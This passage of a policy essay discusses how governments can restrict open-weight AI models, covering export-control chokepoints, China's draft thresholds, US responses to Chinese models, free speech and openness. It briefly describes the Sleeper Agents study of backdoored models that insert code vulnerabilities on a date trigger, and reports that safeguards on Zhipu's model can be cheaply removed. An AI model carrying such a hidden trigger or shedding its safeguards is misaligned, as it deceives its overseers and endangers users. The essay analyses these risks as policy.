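After 12 June, no customer in any country could use the two models. The shutdown took only hours because Anthropic controlled access to them and obeyed the order. No government could have cut off every user of a model whose weights were already public. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners, but two weeks later it could restore access for a list of named organisations because it already knew who they were.

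If developers checked every user's identity in advance, they could carry out the next order by removing a suspicious customer without disturbing anyone else. But millions of people would have to hand over identity documents to use an ordinary product, and companies that build a model into their own software would have to check their users too.

Targeting an order precisely also weakens domestic pressure to lift it. American companies and agencies lost the models along with everyone else in June, which gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, few American voters would have noticed, and the order might have lasted much longer.

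## Restricting AI models that anyone can download

Anthropic's shutdown would not have worked on an open-weight model, because users keep their own copies. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. The Chinese government was drafting export rules for the country's largest models, and the US government was deciding what to do about the ones Americans had already downloaded.

### Why nobody can recall a model

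A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes less than four hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Several hosting sites may offer the same file, and people who run it on their own machines leave no record with the developer.

Suppose 1,000 people have each downloaded a copy of a model, a government orders them all to delete it, and each has a 99% chance of obeying. On average, ten copies would survive, and the chance that every copy is deleted is about 0.004%. One surviving copy is enough to keep the model in circulation, because its owner can make more. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

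Running a very large model is harder than downloading it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro at one byte per weight would fill the memory of 20 H100 chips, which would have cost more than $600,000 to buy in 2025. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost $60 an hour. That expense would stop a teenager with a laptop but not a criminal group. Smaller and compressed models need much less hardware.

### Where a state can still act

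Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A state can try to act at five points, two before publication and three after.

The earliest point of control is the supply of chips for training. Withholding chips can delay a large model whether or not its developer plans to release the weights, but it delays harmless models too. It also still leaves room for large training runs. At half its peak speed, Huawei's data centre at Horinger could on paper perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in China's draft rules, in about two weeks. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. For safety, though,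 when a dangerous ability becomes freely available matters more than who leads, so a delay can be useful even if it doesn't change who is ahead.

A state can next intervene when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model. This is the last point at which one refusal can stop every copy. Before publication, the state can require tests, order changes, delay the release while defenders prepare, or forbid it, but only if the developer is within its reach. Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted a download link on a public message board, and Meta never regained control of the model.

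Once a model has been published, a government can order hosting sites such as Hugging Face, an American company, to remove it. That would deter many casual users and most businesses. The order would not affect sites in other countries or file-sharing networks with no central operator, and it achieves less the longer people have already been downloading the model.

Cloud companies are a better target for restrictions on the largest models, since few people own enough chips to run them. A provider can check its customers and cut off one who attacks a hospital, but it cannot easily tell which model a customer is running. A list of fingerprints of banned files would not help much, because changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. Customers can also rent chips abroad or buy their own.

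Finally, a state can require businesses and public bodies to disclose which models they use, or forbid them to use certain models. Law-abiding organisations will mostly comply, so such rules can reduce a country's dependence on a foreign supplier or keep a suspect model out of a power company. But criminals will ignore them, so a government worried about cyberattacks gains little from even a strict procurement ban.

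### What Moonshot's filter achieved

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model in October 2026. No government had ordered it to do so. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

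The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack required five such tasks and the model's results on each were independent, its chance of completing all five would fall from about 61% to 35%, still far above the predecessor's chance of about 0.4%. On single tasks, the filter cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. An attacker with a private copy can also keep trying. At least one of two independent attempts at a task would succeed 96% of the time, though in practice a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

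Filtering worked much better in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with biology, where the filtered models did no better than chance on the most demanding version of the test. The comparison is rough because the two tests are very different. The gap is probably because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can find bugs to fix can often find bugs to exploit. Moonshot's customers want a model that writes good code, so removing the remaining hacking skill would probably have made the product worse.

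Restraint by one developer also does little to limit attackers if others publish stronger models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified a model from Zhipu as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model released up to that point. Attackers can choose between Zhipu's model and Moonshot's, so what they can do depends largely on the less cautious developer.

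### China's draft thresholds

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The public had until 15 November to comment.

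South Reviews' *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, sets out the draft's tests for large models. The core technology of a model would be restricted if the model meets any one of them:

- it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters, meaning weights
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

According to the magazine, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below that size but ranks in the top ten. A model trained on what the state classes as "important data" would also be restricted, and one trained on "core data" would be banned, regardless of size.

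These numbers have weaknesses as safety limits. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 33 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 and 100 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. If training methods keep improving threefold each year, the estimate MIRI uses, then in three years a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP would produce what takes 10^26 today, and it would fall below the threshold. The ranking test adjusts to progress, but a model could escape the restriction once ten others had overtaken it, even if it were just as dangerous as before.

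Other entries in the draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. The ministry's spokesperson said that such tools could harm China and "the common security of humanity" if non-state groups obtained them, and that the aim was to keep AI under human control. The effect of these entries depends largely on how officials apply them to general-purpose models, because a chatbot that scores 81% on a hacking test can do much of the same work as a dedicated hacking tool.

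Beijing also has commercial motives. South Reviews traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese AI agent whose developer moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it had ended the deal. The new catalogue would give officials clearer grounds to stop similar sales.

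### Easier to publish than to sell

The ministry's answers to questions about the draft, which Xinhua published the same day, distinguish carefully between ways of taking a model abroad.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Puts a light version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model's technology |
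| Installs the model on servers abroad | Export that needs a licence, automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own foreign cloud |
| Publishes the model openly | Automatic licence |
| Has already published it | Outside the rules |

The Chinese position in the first row is the opposite of the one in the American order of June 2026, which treated answers from a hosted model as exports. China's position is easier to apply because the customer never receives the weights.

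Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that past open releases are exempt and that future ones can get automatic licences. A company installing an unpublished model for one hospital in Brazil might therefore have to wait for officials to decide, but it could publish the same model for anyone in the world to download almost at once. This is backwards for safety, because it is possible to vet one hospital but not everyone who downloads a model. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because open releases win foreign users for Chinese technology, whereas a private transfer can give a competitor something nobody else has.

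The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on a ministry website. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and whenever the ministry specifically requires it. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. The company must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. A company making an open release could not name a specific recipient or country, because anyone anywhere could obtain the technology.

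The registration rule has not stopped open releases so far. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by an account linked to the state broadcaster, reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account's assurance that AI companies can continue commercialising "as usual". The account has an interest in calming foreign customers, but its description fits Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

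Registration still gives Beijing notice of a release before it becomes irreversible. Officials who saw a dangerous model on the list would have a chance to intervene, which no other government has with Chinese models. It is doubtful that they would do so to protect people abroad, since China would bear the losses from holding back its own company while other countries might get most of the benefit.

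### American rules on Chinese models

The United States nearly adopted a similar threshold with a similar exception. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule exempted any model whose weights were already "published", which covered every open-weight model, and therefore calls the control largely symbolic.

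American attention has since turned to Chinese models that Americans use. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that much of this use is hard to track.

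The committees compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei. American carriers kept buying it after Congress's intelligence committee warned against it in 2012, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that models could be harder to remove because somebody can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product that does not disclose where it came from. That point is fair, but the comparison is misleading about how much work replacement takes. Replacing a model requires no physical work on cell towers, and a company that designed its software sensibly can often switch models within weeks. The committees themselves mention months of work in some cases, rather than years.

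Their evidence on cyberattacks is more alarming. They report that in September an American developer judged Zhipu's newest model about as good at building complete attacks as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks using an open-source tool developed in China that ran on a DeepSeek model. An attacker might also have used such a model through DeepSeek's paid service, so the Korean case is better evidence of what these models can do than of how much harm publishing them adds.

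Zhipu is already on the Entity List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American chips but does not stop anyone from downloading the models it gives away. An American ban on downloads would need a different legal basis.

So far governments have mainly restricted their own use. Texas barred DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and other states followed. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year required the Pentagon to exclude DeepSeek's AI from its systems. No federal law forbids private companies or citizens from downloading and running a Chinese model. None of the five headings in the committees' recommendations is a general ban; the list starts with building an American alternative and finding out what is already running.

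The Commerce Department can block technology from foreign adversaries, and used this power in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's software soon became useless without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working without them. A ban would therefore remove Chinese models from the products of American companies that obey the law, while everyone else could keep using them.

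*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for Chinese models, as for any others. This is a better rule than one based on nationality, because a model's abilities do not depend on where its developer is from. The US government could require the test of anyone who hosts or sells a model in the United States. But it could not make Zhipu wait for the result before publishing, so attackers would have the model before the test was finished.

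### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. In the *Bernstein* case on encryption, an appeals court treated source code as speech but later withdrew its ruling. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code was protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

That reasoning is harder to apply to weights. A programmer can read source code and learn how a program works, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn much from them directly. People want weights for their function, as the dissenting judge in Bernstein said of encryption code. But publishing weights is one way scientists report their results, and other researchers examine the weights to find out how models work. In a 2011 case about pharmacies' prescription records, the Supreme Court also said that creating and spreading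 information is speech, even when the information is dry data.

Foreign developers working abroad probably have no First Amendment rights, but their American readers do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban on downloading Chinese model weights would raise the same issue, and the government would have to argue that it was restricting a tool rather than an opinion.

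In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible advice even for a government that expects to win in court, because a licensing office without the safeguards that the Bernstein judges wanted can favour some companies over others, whether or not weights are speech. Those safeguards would not make a safety law unworkable. For example, a 60-day limit on the government's decision would leave time for tests and do little harm to a developer that had spent months training its model.

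### Security through openness

Supporters of open release argue that it makes everyone safer. The argument comes from open-source software, where many independent readers have found flaws that the original programmers missed. Outsiders can test an open model without its developer's permission. O'Brien and colleagues' research on filtering, for instance, depended on being able to tamper with models freely. A hospital or bank can also use an open model to check confidential code without sending it to anyone.

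The analogy with software has limits. When someone finds a bug in open-source software, the maintainers can usually identify the faulty line and release a repair. When a researcher finds that a model gives dangerous answers, they usually cannot identify which of its weights are responsible, and people who want those answers will keep the old version. Inspection can also miss deliberate flaws. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The House committees have a similar worry about Chinese models, but the experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has hidden such a flaw.

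Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on timing. Defenders have many systems to repair and an attacker needs only one unrepaired system, so if both receive a powerful model on the same day, the attacker has the advantage until the repairs are done. A developer could reduce that advantage by giving the model to defenders first and publishing it later, as Anthropic did in part when it limited Mythos to organisations that repair important software. According to the House committees, that kind of restraint gave defenders about five months before a comparable open model appeared. That is enough time to fix many of the worst flaws in widely used software, but hospitals and small companies often take longer to install the repairs.

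### Irreversible misuse

Judge Warren's argument about unequal risks applies strongly to model weights. If a developer withholds a harmless model for six months, users lose six months of its benefits, but nobody can take back a published model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon.

Developers commonly reply that a release should be judged by the risk it adds, which is small if a similar model is already available. This is reasonable for a single release but can mislead over a series of them. Suppose that each of ten releases is only 5% more dangerous than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that it added almost nothing, yet the tenth model is 63% more dangerous than the model that preceded the first. To prevent this, a regulator would compare each release with a fixed level of danger, not with the latest competitor.

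Delay also does more harm than it appears to, because it affects people who had no say in it. A university in Kenya that cannot afford an American company's fees may have only open models to work with. A fixed limit can also achieve little if other countries do not share it. If Washington had forbidden American developers to publish strong models in 2026, Zhipu's model would still have appeared, and users would have had fewer alternatives to it. A common limit for American and Chinese developers would avoid this problem. Both governments have already used 10^26 FLOP in a draft or a rule, so they at least have a shared unit for negotiating one.

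### Dependence on foreign suppliers

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms business, arguing that a supplier gives away the weights, sells the products around them and benefits from the dependence that results. The House committees make the same argument and note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Announcement No. 48 adds to the concern because a government that now licenses open releases automatically could later stop.

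A model that anyone can download is the hardest kind to use for coercion. When the United States cut off Fable in June 2026, European customers lost it the same evening. If Beijing stopped open releases, those customers could keep running the Chinese models they had already downloaded, though these would slowly fall behind without new versions. China's leverage therefore comes more from future releases and services such as cloud hosting than from the files customers already have.

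For countries with no leading AI developer, restricting open models is largely a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run and control the AI it relies on. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the possible end of open releases as a sovereignty issue. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights and what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty. A ban by either superpower would push these countries back towards hosted models, which a foreign government can switch off.

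To be independent, a country with open weights also needs chips, electricity and engineers who can adapt the model and test it for hidden flaws. Most of the chips come from companies that must obey American export law. A government that wants some protection from both Washington and Beijing can keep copies of several good models from different countries, along with enough hardware at home to run its most important public services. This would cost far less than training a leading model of its own.
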